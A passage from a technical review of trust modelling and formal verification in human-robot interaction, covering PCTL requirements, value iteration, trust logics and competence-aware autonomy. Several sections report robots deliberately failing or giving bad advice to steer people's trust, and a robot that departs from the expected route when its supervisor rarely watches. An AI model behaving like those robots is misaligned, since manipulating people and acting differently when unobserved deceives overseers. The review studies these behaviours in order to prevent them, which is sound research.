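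Staged failures are usually defended as calibrating trust for the person's benefit. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to carry the glass safely would step in if they knew the truth, and the staged failures lead them to do so, which saves the glass. This defence does not cover the plates, where the misled person scores 2 instead of 4.

Even for the glass, the reply covers only one decision. Suppose a person thinks the robot succeeds 90% of the time with every object, then lowers that estimate to 40% after the robot drops the bottles. Their error about the glass shrinks from 80 percentage points to 30, but their error about the bottles grows from 10 to 60, so the next day they may clear the bottles themselves.

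### Separating correction from exploitation

One remedy is to require that the person's trust match the robot's ability. A model can check this by comparing the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with the true chance, as *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) does. If the model has only one trust value for the whole robot, the robot can satisfy this requirement by deliberately dropping bottles, whereas a separate estimate for each kind of object would reveal the person's false belief about bottles as an error. How well the requirement works therefore depends on how accurately the model describes what people believe.

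Designers can also change the reward to discourage a robot from manipulating people. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at 15 sites. The robot gives bad advice on purpose, lowering trust further, if it assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends, but not if it assumes that they fall back on their own judgement. A bonus for gaining trust largely removed this manipulation, except near the last site, where there was little future trust to gain. In one setting with low initial trust, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsened the mission score from −768 to −833.

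How large should such a bonus be? Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give a way to limit its cost. At each step the robot receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is the discount on future reward, and Φ is a function that the designer chooses. When the bonuses are added up with discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel. What remains depends only on the first and last states, which limits how much task reward the robot will sacrifice.

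The 2023 paper uses the bonus to raise trust, but the theorem allows other functions. A designer could set Φ to 0 when trust matches ability and let it fall to −1 when the gap between them is widest. The robot would then give up at most one point of task reward for better calibration. However, it could still mislead the person during the task as long as trust was accurate at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel. A limit on the gap at every step would prevent this, and the next section explains how to state such requirements in logic.

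A good test of a robot's action is whether the robot would do the same thing if the person already knew its abilities and goals. This is better than a ban on lowering trust, which would also rule out an honest warning. Losey and Sadigh compute what the robot would do with such an informed person, so a designer can use that as a baseline for the policy under review. Dropping bottles on purpose and bringing one plate both fail the test. Moving the bottles before the glass, as in Chen and colleagues' trials, passes because the order would make almost no difference to an informed person and every success is real.

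The test needs an exception for true statements, which would be pointless if the person already knew everything. It also flags harmless behaviour. Zahedi and colleagues' robot would not take the expected route for a supervisor who had the right map, yet following a supervisor's expectations is often reasonable. The robot also departs from the expected route once the supervisor rarely watches, which is more worrying but passes the test. If the supervisor preferred that route because of something missing from the robot's map, such as a wet floor, they would probably not find out in time. Showing the supervisor the robot's map would address this directly. The framework allows such explanations, but the experiment offered the robot only the two routes.

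### Honest signals

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends that robots share their capabilities, limitations and confidence to align people's trust with the robots' ability. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that a robot give subtle warnings or ask for confirmation at critical steps when a user seems to trust it too much. In an MDP these are extra actions, and the modeller needs to know how often people heed them.

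A robot can lose influence over people by making its intentions clear. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, 30 people in a driving simulator met each of three versions of a merging car 20 times. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for a version that made clear it intended to give way, 2 for one that was deliberately unpredictable, and 3 for one that switched between the two. But drivers increasingly took advantage of the clear version and blocked its merges, while the switching version kept its influence over drivers about as well as the unpredictable one.

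Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, try to gain influence without hiding the car's policy. The car commits publicly to a rule for when it will nudge forward at a junction, given whether it intends to go or wait. A driver with trust θ, between 0 and 1, then forms the belief

(1 − θ) × prior belief + θ × belief after fully trusting the signal

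Below some level of trust, no signal changes what the driver does. Suppose a driver initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and drives cautiously only if she thinks the chance is at least one third. Even a signal that proves the car is going will make her cautious only if her trust, θ, is at least 1/6. People who over-trust a machine are usually well above such thresholds, so a warning has a good chance of working on those who need it most, provided that their trust in the machine's ability extends to what it tells them. Peng and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

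A public rule can still steer people against their interests. Peng and colleagues illustrate persuasion with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. After such a report the probability of guilt is one half, so the judge, who breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, and half of those convicted are innocent.

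The judge knows all this, yet is right only 70% of the time, as often as if they acquitted everyone. A fully informative investigation would have made every verdict correct. An honest signalling rule therefore also needs to be tested to see whether people make better decisions, by their own standards, with the signal than without it.

### When the machine must decide how far to trust a person

The same mathematics can describe a machine's trust in an adviser. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) treat the adviser's reliability, λ, as the hidden state, which the machine infers from the advice. In their model, the adviser suggests action σ in state s with probability proportional to e^(λQ(s,σ)), where Q is the machine's estimate of the action's long-run value. An adviser with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high λ nearly always suggests the action with the highest Q.

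Suppose three actions have values 5, 4 and 3, and the machine assigns equal probability to the adviser having λ = 0 or λ = 5. The probability that λ is 5 rises to 75% if the adviser suggests the best action and drops to 2% if the adviser suggests the second-best. In practice the machine is also uncertain about the state, so surprising advice may instead change its estimate of the state.

The machine can ask for advice but incurs a penalty for doing so. In a simulated chase on a grid, it scored −10.8 per trial without advice and −7.4 with a good adviser, almost the same score as a machine that was given the adviser's reliability at the start. With a random adviser, it soon stopped asking and averaged only 0.33 requests per trial. A machine with λ wrongly set to 5 asked the random adviser 21.6 times and needed 85 steps to catch its target, compared with 35 without advice.

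Advisers can also tire or improve. A machine that assumed a 5% chance at each step that its adviser's reliability would change adapted faster when it did. But with the random adviser, the machine kept asking for advice to check whether the adviser had improved. It asked 5.75 times per trial and scored −12.6, worse than with no advice. All the advisers were simulated, and none became less reliable from being asked too often, as a person might.

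Under this method, the robot rates advice using its own estimates of value, so a person who correctly warns of a danger missing from its model looks unreliable. A designer can weight suggestions by the person's estimated reliability, but a command to stop should take effect whatever the estimate is.

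## Stating the requirements and computing the answer

To check a joint model of a person and a machine, analysts must first specify which event to avoid, its highest acceptable probability and the period over which that limit applies. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such requirements exactly, but a formula can still differ from what its author meant.

### From labels to formulas

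The modeller first attaches labels such as "accident" or "goal" to states. PCTL combines labels with "not" (written !) and "and" (&), and has three basic ways to describe how a run unfolds:

- X a: a holds in the next state.
- a U b: b holds at some point, and a holds in every state before that ("until").
- a U<=k b: the same, but b holds within k steps.

Two abbreviations are enough for most requirements. F a ("eventually") means that a holds at some point, and G a ("always") means that a holds at every point.

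Each of these expressions is true or false of a single run. The operator P puts a bound on the probability that such an expression is true. The formula `P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "accident" ]` is true in a state if the probability of an accident within five steps of that state is at most 5%. Because the formula is itself true or false in each state, it can be part of a larger formula. PRISM's logic, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues set out in their 2022 survey, adds an operator R for expected totals, such as the number of questions a robot asks.

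These patterns cover much of what an analyst needs for a person and a machine:

| Requirement | Formula in PRISM's notation |
|---|---|
| An accident within five tasks has probability at most 5% | `P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "accident" ]` |
| The robot reaches its goal without an accident first, with probability at least 95% | `P>=0.95 [ !"accident" U "goal" ]` |
| Each takeover request has at least a 99% chance of an answer within ten steps | `P>=1 [ G ("request" => P>=0.99 [ F<=10 "answer" ]) ]` |
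| The robot interrupts the person at most twice on average in five tasks | `R{"questions"}<=2 [ C<=5 ]` |
| Trust stays close to the robot's real ability throughout, with probability at least 95% | `P>=0.95 [ G !"miscalibrated" ]` |
| As few interruptions as possible, with an accident risk of at most 5% | `multi(R{"questions"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "accident" ])` |

The first formula counts steps of the model, not minutes or tasks. It works for the five-task example because each task is one step. In the drone model, each attempt at an image takes several steps, so the same formula would cover only a small part of a mission.

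A robot that never moves satisfies the first requirement. The second rules this out, because "until" requires the robot to reach the goal. A specification therefore usually needs to both limit harm and require progress.

The third formula gives a guarantee for each request separately. If the driver has an independent 99% chance of answering each of 100 requests, the requirement holds, but the chance that the driver answers all 100 is 37%. An analyst who wants a guarantee for the whole journey needs a single P around the whole expression.

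Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that, by the standard convention for expected totals, a run that never reaches the target counts as infinite. Accidents end some runs before the robot has completed all five tasks, so the expected number of questions until completion is infinite for every policy, however small the accident risk. Counting questions until the run ends, whether by completion or accident, gives the 4.95 found earlier for a robot that always asks.

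The fifth formula states the requirement, from the discussion of manipulative robots, that miscalibration stay within a limit at every step. The modeller labels a state "miscalibrated" if the person's estimate of the robot's success rate differs from the true rate by more than, say, 20 percentage points.

The last formula is the design query from the five-task example. A model checker can also compute the whole trade-off curve, as in the drone study, and the people responsible can then choose the limit.

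Some requirements, such as F (a & F b), "visit a and later b", need a richer logic called linear temporal logic (LTL), which allows F, G and U to be nested without a P in between. The software then has to track progress through the formula as part of the model's state. Short formulas are best because, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, computation time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of an LTL formula, whereas it grows polynomially with the size of the model.

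### Maximum or minimum?

Verification checks that every policy meets the requirement, so the model checker compares the maximum probability with an "at most" limit and the minimum probability with an "at least" limit. Synthesis needs only one policy that meets the requirement, so it uses the minimum for "at most" and the maximum for "at least". The five-task example therefore fails the 5% limit under verification but passes under synthesis.

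Which figure a safety claim needs depends on who will make the choices. Take a single task with invented accident probabilities:

| | Person attentive | Person inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts under supervision | 1% | 5% |
| Robot asks first | 0.1% | 10% |

Asking is very safe if the person reads the proposal and useless if the person approves everything. Four analysts could report four different figures from this table:

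- The minimum over all choices is 0.1%, with a robot that asks and a person who pays attention.
- The maximum over all choices is 10%.
- In a game, where the robot must choose well whatever the person does, the best it can guarantee is 5%, by acting under supervision.
- If data show that the person is attentive 80% of the time whichever way the robot acts, the robot's best option is again to act under supervision, with a risk of 1.8%. Asking would give 2.1%.

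The first figure can't support a safety claim, because the solver has chosen the person's behaviour. The second is sound but may be too pessimistic about a robot whose controller the designer also controls. A safety claim can be based on either the game or the human model, and it should specify which. In PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games, the game requirement is `<<robot>> P<=0.05 [ F "accident" ]`. This means that the robot has a policy that keeps the probability of an accident at or below 5%, whatever policy the person follows.

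A claim can validly use the minimum over the robot's own choices if the robot actually runs the policy that achieves that minimum. The analyst should then fix that policy in the model and check the resulting Markov chain, where the maximum and minimum are equal.

### Value iteration on three states

Most model checkers compute these probabilities by value iteration, which repeats one simple update until the numbers settle. Suppose a supervised robot has one long job. After each minute it is still working, has finished or has had an accident, and these are the model's three states. While working, it can go at full speed or slowly:

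| Speed | Still working | Finished | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Let x(n) be the highest probability, under any policy, of an accident within n minutes. With no time left there can be no accident, so x(0) = 0. With n + 1 minutes left, the robot either has an accident in the next minute or is still working with n minutes to go:

x(n + 1) = max(0.02 + 0.90x(n), 0.01 + 0.97x(n))

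The first values are 0.020, 0.038 and 0.054. Full speed gives the larger value in the first twelve updates and slow speed does after that, as the values climb towards 1/3. Going slowly halves the risk per minute, but the job lasts 33 minutes on average instead of ten, so the overall risk is 33% instead of 20%.

If the requirement has a time limit, the number of updates is fixed and the result is exact apart from rounding. The table of survival probabilities in the five-task example came from the same kind of calculation, without the maximum. If there is no time limit, the software needs a rule for when to stop.

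### When the calculation stops too soon

The usual rule is to stop when an update changes the values by less than a chosen tolerance, but values that change slowly can still be far from their final values. With a tolerance of 0.01, the calculation above stops after eight updates and returns 11.4%, about a third of the true maximum. It also identifies the wrong policy as the most dangerous, because full speed still looks worse at that point.

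Real tools use much smaller tolerances, but the problem remains. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and another model checker, Storm, on a small MDP where the correct answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a hundred million, they returned 0.7497. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence that their answer is correct if both use the same stopping rule.

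The values rise from zero, so stopping early underestimates the probability of an accident. Convergence is typically slow in models where a person supervises for a long time and accidents are rare, because each step changes the values little.

Interval iteration fixes this by running a second calculation downwards from 1. Its values, y(n), start at y(0) = 1 and follow the same update. The true answer always lies between x(n) and y(n). After eight updates the two bounds are still far apart, at 11.4% and 85.6%. After 127 updates they are 32.8% and 34.7%, so their midpoint must be within one percentage point of the true answer. Interval iteration gave the right answer for Quatmann and Katoen's MDP in both tools, but took roughly 300,000 updates. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), researchers had no sound stopping rule of this kind until a few years earlier,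 and all model checkers relied on a best-effort rule.

If the robot can also wait, the upper bound y stays at 1 forever, because waiting leaves the state unchanged and the update for y can always keep the old value. Tools avoid this by first finding the groups of states in which a policy can remain indefinitely, merging each group into one state, and keeping only the actions that lead out.

Quatmann and Katoen propose a faster method, which also tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided. For example, if the robot always goes at full speed, the first minute brings an accident with probability 0.02 and leaves the job undecided with probability 0.90. The same probabilities apply to each later minute if the job is still undecided, so the total risk of an accident is 0.02/(1 − 0.90) = 20%, which the method finds after a single update. With more states, the bounds take more updates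 to meet, but the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average in their tests.

### Linear programs and certificates

The same maximum is the solution of a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Here there is one unknown, x, the accident probability from the working state, and one inequality for each action:

minimise x, subject to x ≥ 0.02 + 0.90x and x ≥ 0.01 + 0.97x

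The first inequality gives x ≥ 0.2 and the second x ≥ 1/3, so the answer is exactly 1/3. Larger models have an unknown for every state and an inequality for every available action.

Linear programming suits small models when an exact answer is needed, and problems with several objectives, such as asking as few questions as possible while keeping the accident risk within 5%. It is usually too slow for large models. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports that in well-known tools such as PRISM, value iteration performs much better than linear programming on problems about reaching a target.

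A safety case also has to allow for faults in the software. Chatterjee and colleagues list ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and errors in outside components such as commercial solvers. Their remedy is a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. To certify that the accident probability above is at most 34%, it is enough to put 0.34 into the update once:

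0.02 + 0.90 × 0.34 = 0.326 and 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.34 = 0.3398

Neither result exceeds 0.34, which proves the bound. A false claim of 33% fails the same test, because 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.33 is 0.3301, which exceeds 0.33. Lower bounds on the maximum need extra information to show that the target is reachable. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, generated a verified checker from the proof, and extended Storm to produce the certificates. For an engineer who must convince a regulator, a certificate is better evidence than a tool's reputation, but it proves only that the arithmetic fits the model.

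### Tools and the size of models

PRISM was probably the most widely used model checker for MDPs when Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote their survey. It supports the formulas above, including those with several objectives. PRISM-games is the natural choice when the model must leave the person's decisions open. Storm also reads PRISM's modelling language, so an analyst can run the same file in PRISM and Storm. In their tutorial, Volk and colleagues emphasise Storm's speed and its links to Python, which make it easy to build a model in code, extract the best policy and run further queries on it. Storm also handles POMDPs and interval MDPs.

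The models in this field vary enormously in size:

| Model | States |
|---|---|
| The five-task example | 20 |
| Volk and colleagues' fruit-picking game, with two kinds of fruit and two of each | 90 |
| The same game with four kinds of fruit and four of each | about 22,500 |
| Drone and operator | about 60,000 |
| Robot among pedestrians on an 8 by 8 grid, as a game | 16 million |

Storing the values is rarely difficult, since 16 million states at eight bytes each need only 128 megabytes. The transitions take more space, and building them can take longer than solving the model, as it did in the pedestrian example. The fruit game shows how quickly added detail enlarges a model.

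### Why hidden trust is so much harder

A robot that can't observe a person's trust has to act on its belief about that trust. If trust has two levels and the robot can observe it, the MDP has two states for each situation. If the robot can't observe it, its belief is the probability that trust is high, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The MDP over beliefs then has infinitely many states, so value iteration can't update them one by one.

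With a time limit, the problem remains solvable in principle because only finitely many histories can occur. If each supervised task ends in either a visible success or a caught error, there are 32 histories after five tasks but about 10¹⁵ after fifty. Sometimes many histories lead to the same belief. In the five-task example, a caught error always makes trust low, so the belief depends only on the number of supervised successes since the last caught error, and at most six beliefs can arise. If trust sometimes stayed high after a caught error, as it did in the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, histories would lead to the same belief much less often.

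Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy eventually reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Software can still solve many individual POMDPs. For supervised machines, requirements can often include a time limit because shifts and missions end. A requirement that covers an eight-hour shift is decidable, and it may be closer to what the operator wants to know than a requirement about all future time.

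Approximations give bounds instead of an exact answer. One method computes values only for a finite grid of beliefs and interpolates between them. Suppose one task remains. Acting under supervision carries a 1% accident risk at low trust and 5% at high trust, while a slower alternative carries 3% in either case. The lowest risk is 1% if trust is certainly low and 3% if it is certainly high. For a belief halfway between, interpolation gives 2%, but the true minimum is 3% because both actions average that risk. The interpolated value is too low because it is the risk the robot would face if it could find out the level of trust before acting. Interpolation gives a lower bound on the minimum risk, and the risk of any actual policy gives an upper bound. In this example, adding a grid point at the halfway belief closes the gap between the bounds. In larger models, the software refines the grid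 until the bounds are close enough or time runs out.

Another approach limits how much the policy may remember. In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot can't tell two cells of its grid apart. A policy without memory must make the same move in both cells, so it has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy that remembers enough to go east twice and then south has some chance, because by then the robot is more likely to be in the right cell. The best policy with a given amount of memory can be used, and its risk is known, but a policy with more memory might do better.

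### What simulation can settle

Statistical model checking needs about 18,400 random runs, by a standard bound, to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, but greater accuracy takes many more runs. For example, one of the earlier policies for hidden trust had a risk of 4.8% against a limit of 5%, and distinguishing the two figures takes about 460,000 runs by the same bound.

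The method is useful when trust is hidden, because the simulation can track trust while the policy receives only the observations the robot would have. It can therefore test a policy too complicated for exact analysis, such as a neural network, but the result holds only for that policy.

Quatmann and Katoen note that requirements without a time limit cause trouble here too, because the analyst has to decide when to end a run. In the three-state model at slow speed, nearly 5% of runs are still going after 100 minutes. Counting them as safe would lower the estimated risk from 33.3% to 31.7%, so it is safer to report them separately, as a margin on the result.

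### Requirements about what one party believes of another

The requirements so far can mention trust only through labels on the model's trust variable. Some requirements, however, concern a person's reasons for trust, such as whether the person believes that a machine can do a task or will do it. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced a logic for such statements, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), and an extended version with the same title (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) added worked examples and full proofs.

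Both papers use an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40. He can then keep it all or share it so that each has $20. If both care only about money, Bob will keep it all, so Alice should not invest. In experiments, most people are still willing to invest.

In the logic, such choices result from goals and intentions that the other player can't see. Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who wants a lasting relationship, or an opportunist. An opportunist keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active.

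Bob starts with a belief of 2/3 that Alice is active. When she invests, it rises to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

This is above 70%, so Bob shares if he is an investor. If he had started at 1/3, his belief would have risen only to 60% and he would have kept the money. (One of the examples in the 2019 paper swaps these two starting values, so anyone who reproduces the game should check which is in use.)

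PRTL* defines two kinds of trust that Alice can have in Bob, each as an average weighted by her beliefs:

- Competence trust is her trust that he is able to do the task. For each situation she considers possible, it takes the probability of success under the best intention open to Bob.
- Disposition trust is her trust that he is willing. For each situation, it takes the probability of success under the worst intention that Bob might actually adopt.

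Alice thinks Bob equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She also thinks, wrongly, that an investor shares only three times in four. After she has invested, the values for "Bob shares" are as follows:

| | If Bob is an investor | If he is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Alice's belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

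Bob can always share, so competence trust is 1. The distinction between ability and willingness also applies to machines. In the study by Losey and Sadigh, the robot that brought one plate and stopped was able to carry more but not willing to. A model with a single trust value can't represent that difference.

The gap between 1/2 and 3/8 points to a weakness in the definition. Disposition trust relies on Bob's real decision rule, which Alice doesn't know. Huang and colleagues discuss an alternative that uses Alice's expectations instead, which would give 3/8 in this game. Investing brings her $20 if Bob shares and nothing otherwise, so it beats keeping her $10 only if he shares with probability above 1/2. The defined value of 1/2 would therefore leave her indifferent, but given her own expectation of 3/8 she should keep her money. To predict what a person will do, a modeller should use that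 person's own expectations.

Huang and Kwiatkowska also suggest a test for over-trust. If an agency rates Bob's trustworthiness at q, Alice over-trusts him if her disposition trust exceeds q. For a machine, q could be a measured success rate, in which case the test is only as accurate as that measurement.

Alice weakly depends on Bob if relying on him gives her better prospects than she would otherwise have. She strongly depends on him if, roughly, his decision determines the outcome, but the two papers define this differently. Under the 2017 definition, Alice strongly depends on Bob for a result if her disposition trust reaches a required level and her belief in the result does not. The 2019 definition uses competence trust instead of disposition trust, and also covers cases where Bob could prevent the result. If Alice requires a 90% chance that Bob shares, the values in the table make her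 strongly dependent by the 2019 definition, because her competence trust is 1 and her belief is 3/8, but not by the 2017 definition, because her disposition trust is only 1/2. The 2019 definition seems closer to ordinary usage, since people can depend on someone whose goodwill they doubt.

### Which of these requirements a computer can check

Checking PRTL* is undecidable in general, even for formulas about one agent's beliefs. The cause is similar to that for POMDPs, because trust depends on a belief and the belief depends on the whole history. Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions that a computer can always decide:

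| Restricted version | What it can express | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Events within a fixed number of steps | At most exponential time, and at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory (PSPACE-hard) |
| PRTL*₁ | Requirements without a time limit on one agent's trust, with no trust about trust and further limits on the model | Polynomial memory, but exponential time with known methods (PSPACE-complete) |
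| PQRTL*₁ | Whether an agent eventually becomes certain of a lasting fact | Polynomial time |

The third version is useful for safety. It can express the requirement that once a robot has damaged something, there is at least a 95% probability that the supervisor will eventually be certain of it. But it only works for facts that stay true once they become true, such as "the robot has dropped a glass". It can't be used for "the robot is off course", because the robot may return to its course.

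Neither paper provides a model checker. The 2019 paper names one as the natural next step and recommends starting with BPRTL*. The logics that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe for PRISM and PRISM-games have no trust operators. An engineer can do without these operators in the special case where the person can observe everything relevant, including the machine's goals. Beliefs then become certainties, and the trust operators reduce to ordinary statements about what the machine can or will do.

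### Requirements on the machine's belief about trust

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) took a more practical approach in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*. (This is not the Yu of the reverse-psychology study.) PRTL* describes a person's beliefs about a machine, whereas their requirements describe the machine's belief about the person's trust. The machine computes this belief anyway, so a formula can refer to it directly.

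The machine is an automated car that chooses its route through a town with 12 intersections. On the way it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver may take over. Trust runs from 1 to 7, and the car cannot observe it directly. The model of trust and takeovers comes from an earlier online study of 100 people. One requirement is that the car visits three intersections in order, that trust does not fall too low on the way, and that on arrival the car's estimated probability of trust being at least 6 is at least one half.

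The logic, a form of distribution temporal logic, covers requirements that a run can fulfil in finite time. The planner tracks both the belief and progress through the formula, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability of meeting the requirement. The results were 0.84 for this requirement and 0.73 for a similar one on another route.

As printed, however, the low-trust requirement can never be violated, because trust counts as low only if 1 minus the probability of trust level 1 is negative, and no probability exceeds 1. An analyst can catch such mistakes by computing the maximum probability that the forbidden condition ever occurs. If it is zero, either the system always avoids the condition or the condition is impossible by definition, and it is worth checking which.

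Yu and colleagues then tested the policies on 21 people in a driving simulator. The first requirement held for 18 of them (86%) and the second for 17 (81%), both above the computed values. The agreement is encouraging, but with so few drivers, 18 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 97%, so a much worse system could have produced the same result. The team also judged success partly by the trust beliefs that the model derived from each drive, so if the model overestimates trust, it will also overestimate success.

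The comparison with the shortest route is weaker still. The requirements held in 85% of drives on the trust-aware routes and 77.5% on the shortest ones, and mean trust was 4.60 against 4.39. If there were 40 drives on each type of route, the percentages would correspond to 34 and 31 successes, a difference of three drives. The team also observed that watching the car handle the same incident well several times did not always raise drivers' trust, and that drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time found it hard to trust the car again.

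The requirement is met when the driver's trust is high on arrival, whatever the car's ability. A car that handles trucks badly could satisfy it by choosing roads without trucks, and the driver would then arrive with more trust than the car deserves on the next trip. To prevent this, the formula could instead use the car's belief about miscalibration, with a separate estimate for each kind of incident.

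## Choosing the level of autonomy

In the five-task example, the robot chose before each task whether to act under supervision or ask first. An MDP can include every level of autonomy in the same way if each action pairs what to do with the level at which to do it. "Open the door, verified" and "open the door, unsupervised" are then separate actions with their own probabilities and costs, and the solver chooses the act and the level together. Basich and colleagues use this idea in their competence-aware system, which also learns from people's responses which level suits each situation.

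### Three models in one

A competence-aware system combines three models. The domain model represents the robot's surroundings as an ordinary MDP, in which each action has a cost and the robot aims to reach a goal at the lowest total cost.

The autonomy model contains the autonomy profile, which lists the levels allowed for each action in each situation. Some limits are permanent. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a car that may not drive itself in a school zone and one that may not hand control to a drowsy person. Other limits are tentative, and people can lift them as they gain experience with the machine. The solver considers only policies that stay within the profile.

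The feedback model contains the feedback profile, which gives the probability that the person approves, refuses, overrides or stays silent. These probabilities are initially unknown, and the robot estimates them from the responses it receives. It also estimates what the person does after taking over.

With δ for the robot's own transition probabilities and τ for the person's, the probability that the next state is s′ depends on the level as follows:

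| Level | Probability of moving from s to s′ |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | τ(s, a)(s′) |
| Verified | P(approve) × δ(s, a)(s′) + P(refuse) × [s′ = s] |
| Supervised | P(silent) × δ(s, a)(s′) + P(override) × τ(s, a)(s′) |
| Unsupervised | δ(s, a)(s′) |

The term [s′ = s], which is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise, is included because a refused robot stays where it is. Suppose a robot can open a door with probability 0.8, a person always can, and the person refuses the robot's request or overrides its action 30% of the time. The robot gets through the door with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it asks, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 under supervision, and 0.8 if it acts alone.

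The supervised rule can overstate the risk of an accident when people step in because something is going wrong. In the five-task example, a supervisor with low trust overrides in 9% of tasks, always because of an error, and 1% of tasks end in an accident. If the state does not record that an error is under way, the rule treats overrides as unrelated to errors and gives an accident probability of 0.91 × 0.1 = 9.1%. Supervision then looks only slightly safer than working alone, which has a 10% risk, so a planner has little reason to choose it. Splitting the task into two steps fixes this. The robot first either errs or does not, and the probability of an override then depends on whether it erred.

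The choice of level depends on the costs as well as the probabilities. In one simulation from the 2022 paper, the cost to the person is 10 for driving by hand, 2 for answering a request and 1 for supervising, plus 10 for each override. If the person overrides with probability p, the average cost of supervision is 1 + 10p, which is lower than the cost of driving by hand when p is below 0.9. Unsupervised driving has no cost to the person, so a planner with these costs will choose it wherever the profile allows, unless its model predicts high-cost failures.

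### Permission before a new level

A robot that has only ever asked for approval has to try acting under supervision to learn how often the person would override it. Learning algorithms usually explore by taking some actions at random, which would be dangerous here because the robot might randomly choose to cross a busy road unsupervised.

Basich and colleagues therefore use "gated exploration". The robot considers only levels next to its current one and favours those with low expected cost. If the profile does not yet allow the chosen level, the robot must ask a person, and it adds the level only if the person agrees. The 2022 paper proves that a robot which starts with only levels the person would allow, and follows this rule, never acts at a level the person would forbid. The paper calls this property "level-safety". It does not limit the probability of an accident, since people can permit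 things that turn out badly.

The initial profile also affects safety. The team recommends strict limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones where early tests suggest little risk.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The team defines a system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, so a capable robot has low competence if its supervisor keeps overriding it for no good reason.

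The theorem states that the robot will, in the limit, use the level that matches its competence in every situation, whatever its first guess about the feedback. It relies on these assumptions:

- The person is consistent, and responds to the same request in the same way except for a small amount of noise.
- The probabilities of the person's responses do not change over time and depend only on the current state and action.
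- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The person would permit the best level and every level the robot has to pass through to reach it.

The theorem does not specify how long learning takes. The 2022 paper adds two practical assumptions for its method of refining the model: the robot's own model is accurate wherever the robot may act autonomously, and the person understands the robot well enough to stop actions that would fail.

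### The delivery robot and the car

The first test was a simulated robot that delivers packages on a campus. It had to cross roads with varying traffic and open coloured doors, where the meaning of each colour differed between buildings. At these obstacles it could at first only ask for approval or leave the action to a person. Elsewhere it could act unsupervised. The table gives the percentage of its actions at each level when it repeated the same delivery:

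| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot had stopped asking and used the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still encounter. It still left one action in eight to the person, so it had also learned where it should not act. When the deliveries varied, it needed about 375 responses and 450 episodes to reach nearly the best level everywhere.

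In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before entering that lane, the car had to ask or hand over control. Once in the lane, it could not safely wait for an answer, so the autonomy profile allowed supervised autonomy instead of verified. The designers also limited how far the car could generalise, so approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not count as approval at any other distance. The car learned to pass unsupervised, and reached the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses. It had visited the rest rarely or never. In a safety-critical task, those states may matter most, and the profile has to be strict in them because the robot has learned little there.

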